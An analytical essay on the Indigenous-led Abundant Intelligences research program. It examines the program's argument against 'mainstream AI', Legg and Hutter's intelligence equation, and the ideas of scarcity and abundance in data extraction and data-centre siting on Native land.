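# Abundant Intelligences' case for AI based on abundance rather than scarcity

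## The research program and its central claim

Abundant Intelligences is an Indigenous-led research program on artificial intelligence. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, directs it with Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University's School of Māori Knowledge in New Zealand. Its members ask how to design AI systems based on Indigenous knowledge, and work on prototypes with Indigenous communities in Canada, the United States and New Zealand.

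The program's members criticize what they call "mainstream AI", the AI that large companies and most university laboratories develop. They trace its faults, including bias against women and against non-white and non-Western people, to a narrow Western epistemology, meaning an account of what counts as knowledge and how people gain and check it. They also see a "scarcity mindset", which they contrast with "abundance", their word for regeneration, generosity and reciprocity. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) sets out the case most fully. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, online in October 2024 and in print in 2025. Ceyda Yolgörmez, the third author, is a postdoctoral fellow at Concordia who studies the sociology of machines.

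### People, money and schedule

Lewis, who is Hawaiian and Samoan, is an academic, poet and software designer who began his career in Silicon Valley. That experience led him to ask how a worldview affects which technologies people discover and develop, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, a 2023 article from SSHRC, the Canadian council that funds research in the social sciences and humanities. The team had 37 co-investigators and collaborators at the time, most of them Indigenous. According to the Abundant Intelligences program page, it has since grown to 48, at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations.

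Most of the program's funding comes from a grant from the Canadian government's New Frontiers in Research Fund. OCAD University, whose president emerita is on the team, puts the grant at nearly 23 million Canadian dollars. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *Concordia University*, lists another $500,000 from 2023.

The work happens mainly in "pods", local research groups that are each based in a laboratory and work with nearby Indigenous communities. Lewis and colleagues name four: one at the universities of Lethbridge and Western Ontario, one at the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu, one in New Zealand and one at Bard College in New York State. They hope for at least six. In The Eastern Door's January 2025 interview *Making space for Indigenous AI*, Lewis said the program is arranged this way because researchers find it easy to promise collaboration with an Indigenous community "and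 then not actually do it".

The pods work on three research questions. The first is how researchers can adapt existing computational methods and bring them into Indigenous knowledge systems. The second is how they can develop new computational practices, within Indigenous contexts, that help communities flourish. The third is how they can use what they learn to guide AI in general toward "a more humane future." Only the third needs mainstream developers to listen, so the program could answer the first two well without changing the rest of the industry.

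The grant runs from March 2023 to the end of February 2029. The program divides its work along three "axes", which all run throughout but take turns as the main focus. Integrations, the focus of years 1 and 2, looks for ways to combine Indigenous and mainstream frameworks. In Imaginaries, the focus of years 3 and 4, communities work out what they would want AI to become. Intelligences, the focus of years 5 and 6, takes on technical problems in AI research. Most of the work on technical systems is therefore scheduled for after March 2027. The program also started slowly. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place", meaning hiring staff and writing policies. For these reasons, a shortage of finished systems at the end of 2026 is weak evidence against the program.

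### Indigenous knowledge systems, in the plural

Lewis and colleagues use "Indigenous" for peoples who have historical continuity with societies older than European colonisation, strong and lasting links to their territories, and their own institutions, languages and cultures. They define an Indigenous knowledge system as a body of knowledge that grows out of the circumstances of one such people and has produced "well-tested, long-lasting practices for supporting a thriving community". People often carry this knowledge in forms other than text, such as oratory, ceremony, weaving, song, grieving and celebrating together, and dialogue with ancestors. They write that Indigenous epistemologies include the cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it, along with practices that Western science leaves out.

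The researchers speak of many Indigenous knowledge systems because their definition ties each one to a people and a place. A Hawaiian farmer's knowledge of soil, for example, belongs to Hawaiian land and language, and may not hold in Alberta. The research team alone includes people from 16 Indigenous communities. The systems also disagree with one another. Lewis gave an example in The Good Robot's podcast interview *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022). His Lakota colleague Suzanne Kite says that among her people all stones can speak, though only some will speak to you, while people in other traditions do not count stones among their relations. Anyone who hopes to build AI "from Indigenous knowledge" therefore first has to specify which people's knowledge they mean.

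The definition includes only practices that have sustained a community for a long time, so it makes success part of what an Indigenous knowledge system is. That may well be fair to the history, but a practice can sustain a community for centuries and still not help anyone design software. The definition therefore doesn't establish that these systems would make good foundations for AI.

### From "kin" to data sovereignty

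The idea predates the program. In 2016 Angie Abdilla and Robert Fitch compared Aboriginal Songlines, which map territory orally, with pattern recognition in robotics. In 2018 Lewis, the historian Noelani Arista, the Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis and Kite published "Making Kin with the Machines", an essay on how AI might fit into the circle of human and non-human relations. They wrote it for a competition that invited replies to Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab.

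The four wanted more people in the conversation, and two workshops followed in 2019, with participants from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. A joint position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI came out in 2020. Davidson, writing for CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that supported the project, counted 20 months of discussion across 20 time zones. Many of the participants later helped write the proposal for Abundant Intelligences.

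Lewis introduced the program's vocabulary in a 2021 essay, "From Impoverished Intelligence to Abundant Intelligences". He told The Good Robot that he wrote it to explain concisely what is wrong with mainstream AI research. In his view, the field has narrowed to a single approach, machine learning, which captures only a small part of how people behave intelligently. He said researchers admit this in scientific papers but forget it when they talk to the press or seek funding.

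After the grant, Lewis told SSHRC in 2023, "We don't have an AI ethics problem, we have an AI epistemology problem." He made the same point a little more softly that year in *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences*, a talk at Zurich's university of the arts (ZHdK), and the 2024 paper opens with it. In *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Concordia University's press release on the paper, Lewis described the program as "deconstructing the scarcity mindset".

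"We're not boosters," Lewis told The Eastern Door, but he argued that AI is going to happen and that things will go badly for Indigenous people who ignore it. He would rather "create our own table" than fight for a place at someone else's.

The statements from 2026 are more political than those from 2018, focusing more on who controls AI and less on what kind of being it is. In July the program and Mila, Montreal's AI institute, held a two-day Indigenous AI Gathering. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) reports that the main subject was Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to own and control data that they produce or that others collect about them. Canada's AI minister came to present the national strategy, "AI for All". Soon afterwards the program published an essay by Robert Marinov, a doctoral student at Concordia,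 which, according to Animikii News River's *News spanning the theory to the practice of Indigenous Data Governance* (2026), explains why the slogan had begun to sound like "Inequality for Most". In August Jackson 2bears, a co-investigator, gave a talk on "land-based AI ecologies". The announcement, MUTEK Forum's *Land-Based AI Ecologies, presented by the Indigenous Screen Office* (2026), mentions data sovereignty and community governance alongside reciprocity and sustainability.

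### The argument in four premises

Lewis and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes down to this:

1. Mainstream AI defines intelligence too narrowly.
2. A scarcity mindset drives mainstream AI and leads to extraction, the taking of data, labour, land or resources without consent or fair return.
3. These assumptions cause the harms of mainstream AI, so fixing bias case by case is not enough.
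4. Indigenous knowledge systems offer workable other foundations.

Therefore people should also build AI on Indigenous knowledge systems.

The word "also" keeps the conclusion modest. Lewis told The Good Robot that Indigenous people do not have "some lock on the right way to do this", and the paper presents their knowledge systems as one way among others to rebuild the foundations of AI. The authors also acknowledge doubt about premise 4. The largest risk they list is that combining Indigenous knowledge with computation may be too difficult, or may not change AI research in the ways they think necessary.

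The argument depends on Premise 3 more than the premise's length suggests. An engineer could agree that the field's idea of intelligence is narrow, and even that companies take too much, but still reply that better data and stricter review will deal with the harms. If so, Indigenous communities may still have good reasons to build AI in their own way, but the rest of the field has much less reason to change its foundations.

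### Epistemology, ethics or incentives

Lewis traces the problem with AI to its designers' assumptions, whereas calling it an ethics problem roughly implies that developers know what they are making and behave badly, or lack rules to stop them. If designers take for granted that a user is an individual who puts personal well-being first, they will leave trust, care and community out of the system, even if they are conscientious and follow every rule. On this view, bias is a symptom of those assumptions, and correcting biases one by one does not remove the cause.

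The slogan draws the contrast too strongly, and the paper does not keep to it. Some pages after the opening line, it describes AI's epistemic failings as "inextricably linked" with its ethical ones. The Zurich version, in which AI does not have an ethics problem "so much as" an epistemology problem, is easier to defend.

Lewis told The Good Robot that engineers have defined bias in a way that suits computation, as a skew in the sample or the data that a mathematical correction can fix. His best illustration of the problem with this definition is a town (he had Britain in mind) that has put up cameras everywhere, connected them to a central system and added facial recognition. Even if the software had no such skew, the town would still be watching all its inhabitants all the time. Lewis says the bias lies in "the systems above", in the judgement that "this is an acceptable way to run your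 society", so an engineer who checks only the algorithm and the data is looking at the wrong level.

The example shows that a system can do harm even when its error rates are fair. Equal accuracy can even make surveillance more thorough. So the second half of premise 3, that fixing bias case by case is not enough, seems right.

It gives much less support to the first half. In a real town, the cameras are there because of a council with a budget, a police force, a company with equipment to sell and laws that permit the arrangement. Parliament could ban the network without anyone revising their idea of intelligence. Lewis's own analogy in the same interview suggests the same. He compares bias in computing to the North American towns where non-white people predictably end up on one side, which he attributes to a "morass of legislation, custom migration patterns, conflict". Those causes are above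 the level of personal choice, as he says, but most of them are not theories of knowledge.

Commercial incentives are an equally serious rival explanation. At the Mila gathering, the geneticist Krystal Tsosie, of the Diné (Navajo) Nation, described how for-profit companies use health data from Indigenous communities and then often sell the resulting treatment at prices those communities cannot afford. The profit motive fully explains this. An executive who held a relational view of intelligence but answered to the same shareholders would be under pressure to do the same. The paper's support for its claim that a scarcity mindset motivates extraction is also uncertain, because it cites Shoshana Zuboff and Julie Cohen, who write about the business model of surveillance capitalism and about the law that sustains it.

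Changes in law can also work on their own. Animikii News River reported in July 2026 that the Tulalip Tribes now have the same access to Washington State's health data as any other public health authority, and that every data-sharing agreement the state signs includes an appendix on tribal data sovereignty. This case is about data, not AI, but it involves the sort of harm the program is concerned with, and a contract addressed part of that harm.

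The program has a fairly good reply, which is that incentives and laws contain assumptions too. Privacy rules based on individual consent let each member of a nation say yes or no, but give the nation no say over data that describe it. These rules write into law the assumption that the user is a lone individual, and First Nations in Canada had to write their own principles of ownership, control, access and possession to get around it. Incentives also reflect assumptions, because funders choose what to pay for partly based on what they can imagine. Lewis recalls a fellow panellist who doubted that engineers in the Global South, if they had been the first to work on autonomous vehicles, would have started with self-driving cars rather than vehicles for large numbers of people.

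The reply makes premise 3 impossible to test, though, if every statute and every business model counts as the expression of a worldview, because no harm could then have another cause. The paper offers no measurements that would help, and its authors declare that they used no data. A useful test would compare developers who face the same commercial pressures and the same law but start from different ideas of knowledge. The pods cannot supply that comparison, because they differ from a technology company in more than their epistemology. They are also funded by public grants, have nothing to sell and share decisions about data with the communities concerned. If their systems turn out to do less harm, any of those differences could be the reason.

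## Intelligence as an individual's property or as a relationship

To defend premise 1, that mainstream AI defines intelligence too narrowly, Lewis and colleagues list assumptions they find throughout computing and criticise one well-known definition of intelligence. The criticism is easier to check because the definition comes with an equation.

### Five assumptions in computing

According to Lewis and colleagues, people who design computer systems commonly take for granted that:

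1. the user is an individual;
2. that individual puts her own well-being first;
3. culture is secondary, a by-product of something more basic;
4. text can be separated from its context;
5. the only useful knowledge is instrumentally rational, meaning that it serves as a means to some goal.

"Abundant Intelligences" claims that engineers favour these ideas because they are easy to put into code. It offers little evidence and mostly asserts the list. The one finding it quotes beside the list, that software copes poorly with the nuance of human activity, comes from Ackerman's 2000 paper on tools for group work.

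Lewis and colleagues make a stronger argument about the word "appropriately". In 2016 Stone and colleagues defined intelligence as the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Lewis and colleagues reply that nobody can tell what is appropriate without knowing the environment, which consists largely of the culture of the people who live there. Speaking first at a meeting, for example, may be seen as initiative in one town and bad manners in another. Anyone using the definition to tell clever behaviour from foolish must therefore first specify what counts as appropriate.

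### Legg and Hutter's equation

The main target is a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for a fly, a person or a chatbot, so they left out senses, bodies and inner workings. Their equation is:

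Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π (pi) is the agent: any rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward, which is a number. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
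- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Take an invented case with only two environments, both in a fishing village. In one, the reward is the size of the agent's own catch, and the shortest description takes 2 bits, for a weight of 1/4. In the other, the reward depends on whether every household eats, and the description takes 3 bits, for a weight of 1/8. (Real descriptions would be far longer.)

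| | Own catch (weight 1/4) | Every household eats (weight 1/8) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.1125 = 0.2125 |

Agent A ranks as more intelligent. Agent B's lead, in feeding the village, is larger, but it counts for less because that goal takes one more bit to write down.

The rewards are chosen before the calculation begins, and the equation doesn't determine who should choose them. Legg and Hutter come close to raising this question when they answer critics, writing that reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment" and that a more accurate framework would have a separate system for goals. They then put the goals back into the environment for convenience, without discussing whose interpretation it is.

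The sum includes every reward rule that anyone could program, Hawaiian ones among them, so a defender could answer that nobody has to choose. But the equation gives more weight to goals that are simpler to state. A goal that takes a hundred more bits to state counts 2^100 times less, and rules of good conduct that depend on who is present, what season it is and what happened last time take many bits. Lewis and colleagues do not make this argument, though it would support their case better than the two they do make. It fits their complaint that Western science climbs a "ladder of abstraction" towards simple universal principles.

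Legg and Hutter hoped that basing the measure on computation would free it from any particular culture. They admit they did not fully succeed, because the length of a program depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language, and changing the reference machine can change the ranking. Suppose another language has a short command for sharing, so the two weights in the village swap. Agent A then scores 0.15 and agent B 0.275. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects the principle behind the weights, Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

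None of this shows that mainstream AI is based on the equation. No computer can calculate Υ exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Lewis and colleagues themselves write that most AI researchers do not seem concerned with defining intelligence. But whenever developers train a system by reinforcement learning, they do use the equation's underlying set-up, an agent that learns to collect reward. So a fault in the equation is evidence about a way of thinking, and only indirectly about any product.

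### The dispute over Gottfredson

One of the program's two objections concerns the definition's origin. Lewis and colleagues argue that Legg and Hutter's conception "relies heavily" on the framework of a statement Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. It described intelligence as "a very general mental capability" involving reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and claimed that the IQ scores of Black and Hispanic Americans cluster below those of white Americans. Lewis and colleagues report that Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 did not reply. They add that only ten signatories counted as experts on measuring intelligence, and that 20 had taken money from the Pioneer Fund, the main funder of research meant to prove Black people genetically inferior.

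Legg and Hutter's text gives that charge little support. In the December 2007 preprint, they build their working definition from ten others, including those of Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and the American Psychological Association. Gottfredson's is not among the ten. It appears in the next subsection, a survey of further definitions, after they have stated their own. Lewis and colleagues also write that the pair's only disclaimer was that they did not completely agree with her. In the preprint, they express less disagreement than that, calling their definition "not in conflict" with hers, only "more abstract and general".

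They do rely on Gottfredson elsewhere. In their introduction, they ask whether intelligence tests reflect the race, culture or class of the people who write them. They answer that the situation "is not as bad as it is sometimes made out to be", and cite Gottfredson's statement for the claim that experts broadly agree. A reader who knew how the signatures were collected would find that less reassuring. But the passage is about human IQ tests, and the equation would be the same without it.

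Even if the definition had come straight from Gottfredson, that would not settle whether it is a good one. Lewis and colleagues partly concede this when they call her wording "fairly standard" and "seemingly workable". A definition's origin matters if people accept it on its author's authority, or if the original fault survives in its content. The single scale may be such a fault. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that Υ puts all agents on one scale, but Lewis and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Cave on how people used such a ranking to justify colonial rule and eugenics. That history is a reason to be careful about ranking people by one number, whether or not Gottfredson influenced the definition.

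### Can an environment contain a society?

Lewis and colleagues also object that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as something a self-contained agent has. This description is accurate, since Legg and Hutter call intelligence "a property of an individual" who interacts with an external environment, and say that practically every proposed definition shares this feature. Lewis and colleagues give them some credit for treating intelligence as an effect of abilities such as reasoning, which comes close to their own view that it depends on the exchange between agent and environment. But they argue that Legg and Hutter miss the "web of relations" that was there before the agent arrived.

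One reply is that an environment can contain other agents, and therefore families, courts and villages. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who defined intelligence as the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture, and they answer that culture is part of the agent's environment. An agent that could not tell when it had given offence would lose reward in many simulated societies. The equation can also score a group, such as a canoe crew, as a single agent, because the crew takes in observations and acts on them.

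This reply addresses the claim that the definition ignores society, but not the problem that someone has to draw a line between agent and environment before scoring starts. The agent then gets the whole score, even though parents, teachers and a language may have contributed much of its ability. This hardly matters when comparing two chess programs. It matters more when people treat the score as a measure of worth, or credit a language model with the skill of the millions who wrote its training text. Legg and Hutter's definition is a usable measure of performance when someone has already fixed the goals and the boundary, but it leaves out a good deal as an account of what intelligence is.

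### The relational view

In the abstract that ZHdK published for his talk, Lewis instead places knowing "within a web of relationships amongst humans and non-humans". The image that he and his co-authors use most comes from Leroy Little Bear, a Blackfoot elder and scholar: the human brain is like a station on a radio dial, deaf to all the other stations on which animals, rocks and trees are broadcasting. They print the sentence as a quotation, but it is a paraphrase by the broadcaster Don Hill, who spent a day hiking with Little Bear among the rock carvings of southern Alberta. Little Bear goes further in the words that Hill quotes directly in *Listening to Stones*. He says that everything consists of energy waves, that these waves are spirit, and that they do the knowing: "It is not you that knows." In his account, a person is a conduit, and people go on vision quests to pick up what lies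 outside their usual range.

This is a claim about what the world is made of, which goes well beyond saying that people learn from their surroundings. The three traditions in *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) differ from this claim and from one another.

Noelani Arista begins with the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child from whose body the first taro plant grew. His younger brother, also named Hāloa, tended the plant, and it has fed the Hawaiian people ever since. Arista suggests thinking of AI as "ʻĀIna", a pun on *ʻāina* (land), and treating it as people should treat whatever nourishes them. She would judge the relationship by *pono* (balance or rightness), which she says cannot be reduced to one individual's benefit. In her view, current AI fails that test because people imagine it as a tool or slave that increases its developers' prestige and wealth.

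Archer Pechawis writes about Plains Cree, a language that classes everything as animate or inanimate. A record player is animate, for example, while a record is inanimate, and certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them. In early 2018 he asked dinner party guests, mostly Native friends from several nations, whether AI could join their circle of kinship. Most opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had already arrived as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge keeper, immediately worked out how to address such a relative (*nisîmis* for a younger sibling) and said he would accept one, "yes, but with a proviso", though he thought many Cree people would flatly refuse. Pechawis concludes that the machines are kin.

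Suzanne Kite, writing from Lakota thought, holds that spirits come from elsewhere and that people cannot make them, so the question is whether a machine already contains one. In this view, stones are ancestors that see, know and speak. Since computers are made of materials from the ground, she argues, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines.

Lewis told The Good Robot that what makes him an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community would not necessarily make him an intelligent member of American society. His measure includes what a person contributes to the community and its territory as well as to himself. He added that he is only beginning to learn what this means in his own community. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, another of Legg and Hutter's ten, similarly defined intelligence as skill in getting what you want from life within your own sociocultural context.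 But Sternberg's definition counts only the individual's goals, while Lewis also includes the community's.

These examples support three separate claims, which the program tends to run together.

The weakest version of the relational view is that intelligence depends on relationships. People learn language, skills and most of their knowledge from one another, and a child nobody spoke to would grow up unable to do much that anyone calls intelligent. Almost everyone accepts this, and Legg and Hutter could accept it too without changing their formal definition of intelligence.

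A much stronger claim is that intelligence consists in relationships. A gifted navigator stranded alone on an island would keep all of her intelligence if it only depended on her teachers, but would lose some of it if it consisted in her relationships with other people. Little Bear would probably object that she isn't alone, since the wind and the stars are with her. Lewis's Hawaiian example does not establish the stronger claim, because it concerns what a community recognises as intelligent, and communities could disagree about that while judging an ability that each person has. Lewis and colleagues conflate the two when they move from "our attributions of intelligence" to intelligence itself. The Cree toy is a better model for the stronger claim, since its status does change when someone plays with it. But animacy in Cree is partly grammatical, and it isn't the same as intelligence.

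The claim that machines can be kin is about how to treat them, and doesn't depend on either view of intelligence. Kite says she is not arguing about which entities "display enough intelligence to deserve relationships". Many people count a dog as family without having a theory of canine intelligence. Pechawis's guests could value kinship as much as he does and still turn the machines away.

Premise 1 depends only on the weakest of these and on the point from the fishing village that somebody has to choose the goals, so someone who doubts that stones can talk can still accept the premise.

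### The assumptions and the language models of 2026

A chatbot still usually serves one person, who asks from one account and gets an answer. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its replies, they reward whatever pleased the rater. This comes close to assuming that she puts herself first, though she may be asking on behalf of her family or her nation.

The assumption that culture is secondary fits language models much less well. A language model learns from an enormous record of what people have written to one another. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups such models with earlier inventions, such as Wikipedia, that let people draw on the experience of others. On that view, culture is most of what a model contains. The better complaint is that the record overrepresents peoples who write a lot and publish online, while much Indigenous knowledge is held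 in song, ceremony and practice.

The contrast between text and context also needs correcting. Language models do use context, because they relate each word to the words around it, but most of that context is more text. In "365 Days of Aloha", a Facebook project, Arista shared one word a day to deepen people's understanding of *aloha*. She imagined that she was "training a virtual audience", found that definitions weren't enough, and began to add images, chants, hula and recordings. Models that take in sound and video can now use such material, but they still lack what Lewis calls protocol, the rules about who may speak to whom and which earlier conversations the speakers need to know about first.

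A model will write an elegy as readily as a business plan, so its output is not limited to instrumental knowledge. But researchers still assume that knowledge is instrumental when they judge these systems. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that consciousness, emotion and the soul are relevant to their goal only so far as they measurably affect performance.

The broad gains in AI capability since the program began count against one reading of premise 1. In 2022 Lewis told The Good Robot that no standard AI model could deal with the complexity of acting well towards a community and its territory. If he meant that a system built on a narrow idea of intelligence would stay narrow in what it can do, he was wrong, since a current model can discuss both *pono* and the duties of an older sister at length.

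Gains in capability don't determine which goals an agent should pursue. An agent that scored 0.95 in both fishing environments would beat A and B under either set of weights, but someone would still have to tell it whether to fill its own boat or feed the village that day. Similarly, a model that can reason from many cultures' points of view has to start from one of them when nobody specifies which, and its developers largely decide that starting point through their choices of data and ratings.

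Cultural skew would therefore show up more in a model's default answers than in its test scores. Researchers could look for it by asking a model about family, authority or land without saying who is asking, then comparing its answers with those of people from different cultures. Comparing whole countries would be easiest but would miss most of what concerns the program. Pechawis puts Indigenous people at 2 percent of the U.S. population, so a representative survey of 1,000 Americans would include about 20 of them, from many different nations.

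## What scarcity and abundance mean in the argument

According to Premise 2, a scarcity mindset drives mainstream AI and leads to extraction. The program uses "scarcity" and "abundance" mainly to describe how people treat one another and the places they live in, rather than in the everyday sense of having too little or plenty of something.

### What the program means by abundance

Lewis and colleagues give the word four parts:

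- regeneration, which means leaving more for future generations than we take;
- generosity, which means sharing with the other beings in the same place;
- reciprocity, which means that people and those beings must work to sustain one another;
- plurality, which means many kinds of intelligence and many possible futures.

Plurality is separate from the other elements of abundance, since a company could build a different AI for every culture on earth and pay nothing to the people it learned from. Quantity still matters too. A village that shares everything but goes hungry isn't abundant in this sense, because Abundant Intelligences also uses "abundant" to suggest material and spiritual sustenance.

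The rule about future generations is too weak if taken literally. Suppose a bed of 1,000 clams grows by a tenth each year. A village that takes 200 in the first year leaves 900, far more than it took, but if it keeps taking 200 a year, the bed runs out in the eighth year. If it takes 80 a year, the bed grows to about 1,230 in the same time. The word "regeneration" suggests the stricter rule of taking less than grows back.

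### Waiwai and the potlatch

One of the paper's sources for the idea is a 2018 chapter by Mary Tuti Baker on *waiwai*, the Hawaiian word for wealth. *Wai* means fresh water, and a Hawaiian writer from Oʻahu translates *waiwai* as "freshwater twofold" in an essay from Torrey House Press. Souza writes in *Wai Governance and the Ancestral Circular Economy* (2024) that a wealthy place was one with access to water, and a wealthy person was someone who could feed the people around them. By that measure, a person who stores plenty of food while their neighbours go hungry is not wealthy.

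The taro terraces that Enos and Tamanaha (2022) describe show why water suits this idea of abundance. A stream enters at the top of a valley, passes through one farm after another and flows into an estuary, where its nutrients feed the fisheries. Anyone who diverts it takes food from everybody below. Enos also worked for over ten years at a farm on Oʻahu that measures the abundance of its land by sales of organic produce. The farm has grown from 24 acres to 281. So this kind of abundance is compatible with markets and growth.

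Ashley Cordes, a co-investigator in the program and a citizen of the Coquille Nation in Oregon, draws on the potlatch, a Pacific Northwest ceremony at which hosts give away wealth. "In a potlatch, the more you give, the richer you are," she told Lincoln (2025), in *Ashley Cordes Is Indigenizing the Algorithm*. She added that debt was the most prestigious thing a person could have, presumably meaning debts guests owed their hosts. She also said that a dollar is only a dollar, while dentalium, a tusk-shaped shell, can be money, sacred jewellery or a potlatch gift.

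Hosts at a potlatch compete to be the most generous, so the winner ends up with fewer goods and the guests with more. Because it keeps competition but changes what people compete at, the potlatch is a better model for changing an industry than an appeal to selflessness would be. However, it only works in a community that honours givers, and a company's shareholders mostly don't.

### A mindset, as opposed to a shortage

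Lewis and colleagues describe the scarcity mindset only by its effects, saying that it "motivates practices of extraction and exploitation". If that is the definition, premise 2 is true by definition and explains nothing. The phrase needs a separate meaning, and the most natural candidate is the belief that there will never be enough for everyone, so one person's gain is another's loss and it is safest to take first and keep what you get.

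That belief differs from scarcity in the economist's sense, which is the fact that resources are limited. A valley has only so much water, whatever its farmers believe. The program's ethic depends on such limits. In Cordes's *Indigenous Currencies* (2025), which compares the gold rush with the "code rush" of cryptocurrency, the guiding principle is "leaving some for the rest". The rule makes sense for clams, timber and river water because people can use them up. An economist's objection that resources are scarce therefore does not refute the program, since that scarcity is the reason for the rule.

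But people help create some shortages. Candace Fujikane, an English professor at the University of Hawaiʻi whose *Mapping Abundance for a Planetary Future* (2021) is another of the paper's sources, argues that capital "must manufacture the perception of scarcity to generate markets". In *Candace Fujikane*, a Green Dreamer interview, she describes a developer who told officials that a piece of land could grow nothing because its official grade was E, the lowest. That grade was for the land without irrigation, and maps of the surrounding area graded similar land B when irrigated.

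Her other example is the summit of Mauna Kea, which old territorial maps label a wasteland. An appraiser argued that the land could not command high rents because it wasn't beachfront, but also that it was the only place in the world for the astronomers' project.

These cases support the idea that talk of scarcity helps people take land. But they reverse the order in premise 2. The developer wanted the land first and then found a reason to call it worthless. He didn't have to believe in any shortage himself.

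### From the mindset to extraction

"Abundant Intelligences" supports its claim that a scarcity mindset leads to extraction with one clause and two citations. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies such as Google claim people's experience as free raw material, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions. Julie Cohen argues in *Between Truth and Power* (2019) that law helped build this economy, partly by letting companies treat personal data as a resource that belongs to nobody until someone collects it.

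Both books support the claim that extraction is systematic, but they give little support to the claim about its motive. If anything, the companies they describe behave as though they had found a limitless supply that was free to whoever took it first, which is closer to a careless belief in plenty than to a fear of want. Zuboff does trace Google's turn to extraction to the dot-com crash, when investors were pressing it for revenue, but Google kept collecting data long after it was rich.

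Other accounts of the same link are more cautious. In Concordia University's press release, the scarcity mindset "contributed to" extraction, which allows for other causes. Enos and Tamanaha list "scarcity-minded policies" alongside "extractive practices" without saying that one causes the other.

In principle, each possible motive leads to different behaviour. A company that takes because it fears running short should slow down once its supply is secure. One that takes for profit will carry on as long as each extra unit is profitable, and one that takes because its rivals do would stop if they all stopped. A defender could answer that someone with a scarcity mindset never feels secure. That may be true of some people, but they would then behave the same way as people who seek profit, so their behaviour couldn't show which motive they had.

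### Data taken without consent

The clearest recent case is Anthropic's downloading of pirated books. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, found that the company, which makes the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. That September it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed books, so it had a lawful but slower and more expensive way to get them. The downloading was extraction in the program's sense until the authors sued, but a wish to save time and money explains it without any scarcity mindset.

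Recent evidence about Indigenous data is more testimony than measurement. Jeff Ward, who runs the Indigenous technology company Animikii, warned in Animikii News River's *InFocus* (2026) that without safeguards, developers can extract and misuse Indigenous knowledge and languages, and that AI is speeding this up. The same newsletter quotes Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne and Lakota computer engineer, who says there is "huge interest" in Indigenous data "simply because it's unpoisoned by those language models", though neither he nor Ward gives figures.

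Running Wolf's remark fits premise 2 better than the book case does. As AI-written text spreads, text that is certain to be human-written becomes harder to find, and developers who worry about running out have a reason to look for it in communities they used to ignore. But that shortage is real and would affect anyone competing for the same material.

Data also differs from clams in that copying doesn't use it up. If a company copies a recording of a song, the community still has the song but loses control over who hears it and what they do with it. "Leave some for the rest" therefore barely applies to data, and the argument has to rely on reciprocity, which requires consent and something in return.

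### Data centres on or near Native land

Data centres do use up resources. Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led environmental group that campaigns against them, was tracking over 100 proposed projects on tribal and rural lands when its director, Krystal Two Bulls, spoke to Democracy Now! in April 2026. Futurism reports that she put the number between 103 and 160. The group's map is crowd-sourced, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026). Because it counts proposals, it shows where developers want to build but doesn't measure how much they have built.

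Turtle Talk's list of projects includes a Google data centre that the City of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, approved in February 2026. The site is on the Osage reservation, and the Osage Nation was still debating the project after the city's approval. The developers want the support of the Osage Minerals Council, which controls the oil and gas under 1.47 million acres.

Two Bulls attributes developers' interest in tribal land to practical advantages rather than a mindset. "We typically have access to large tracts of land," she says in a report that CALÓ News carried, and each nation has its own legal framework, which together make them "the perfect target". The Next Web's *AI's land rush is reaching Native American reservations* adds water, power and tax incentives. A developer who simply wanted the lowest costs would choose the same sites.

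The Next Web also reports that some tribes see an opportunity in ownership stakes, energy sales and jobs. A data centre that a nation has invited and partly owns isn't extraction as the program uses the word, but it could still fail the test of regeneration, because an agreement with its neighbours wouldn't undo its carbon emissions. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary has proposed a 10,000-acre data centre that would raise the state's emissions by an estimated 64%, according to Giving Compass.

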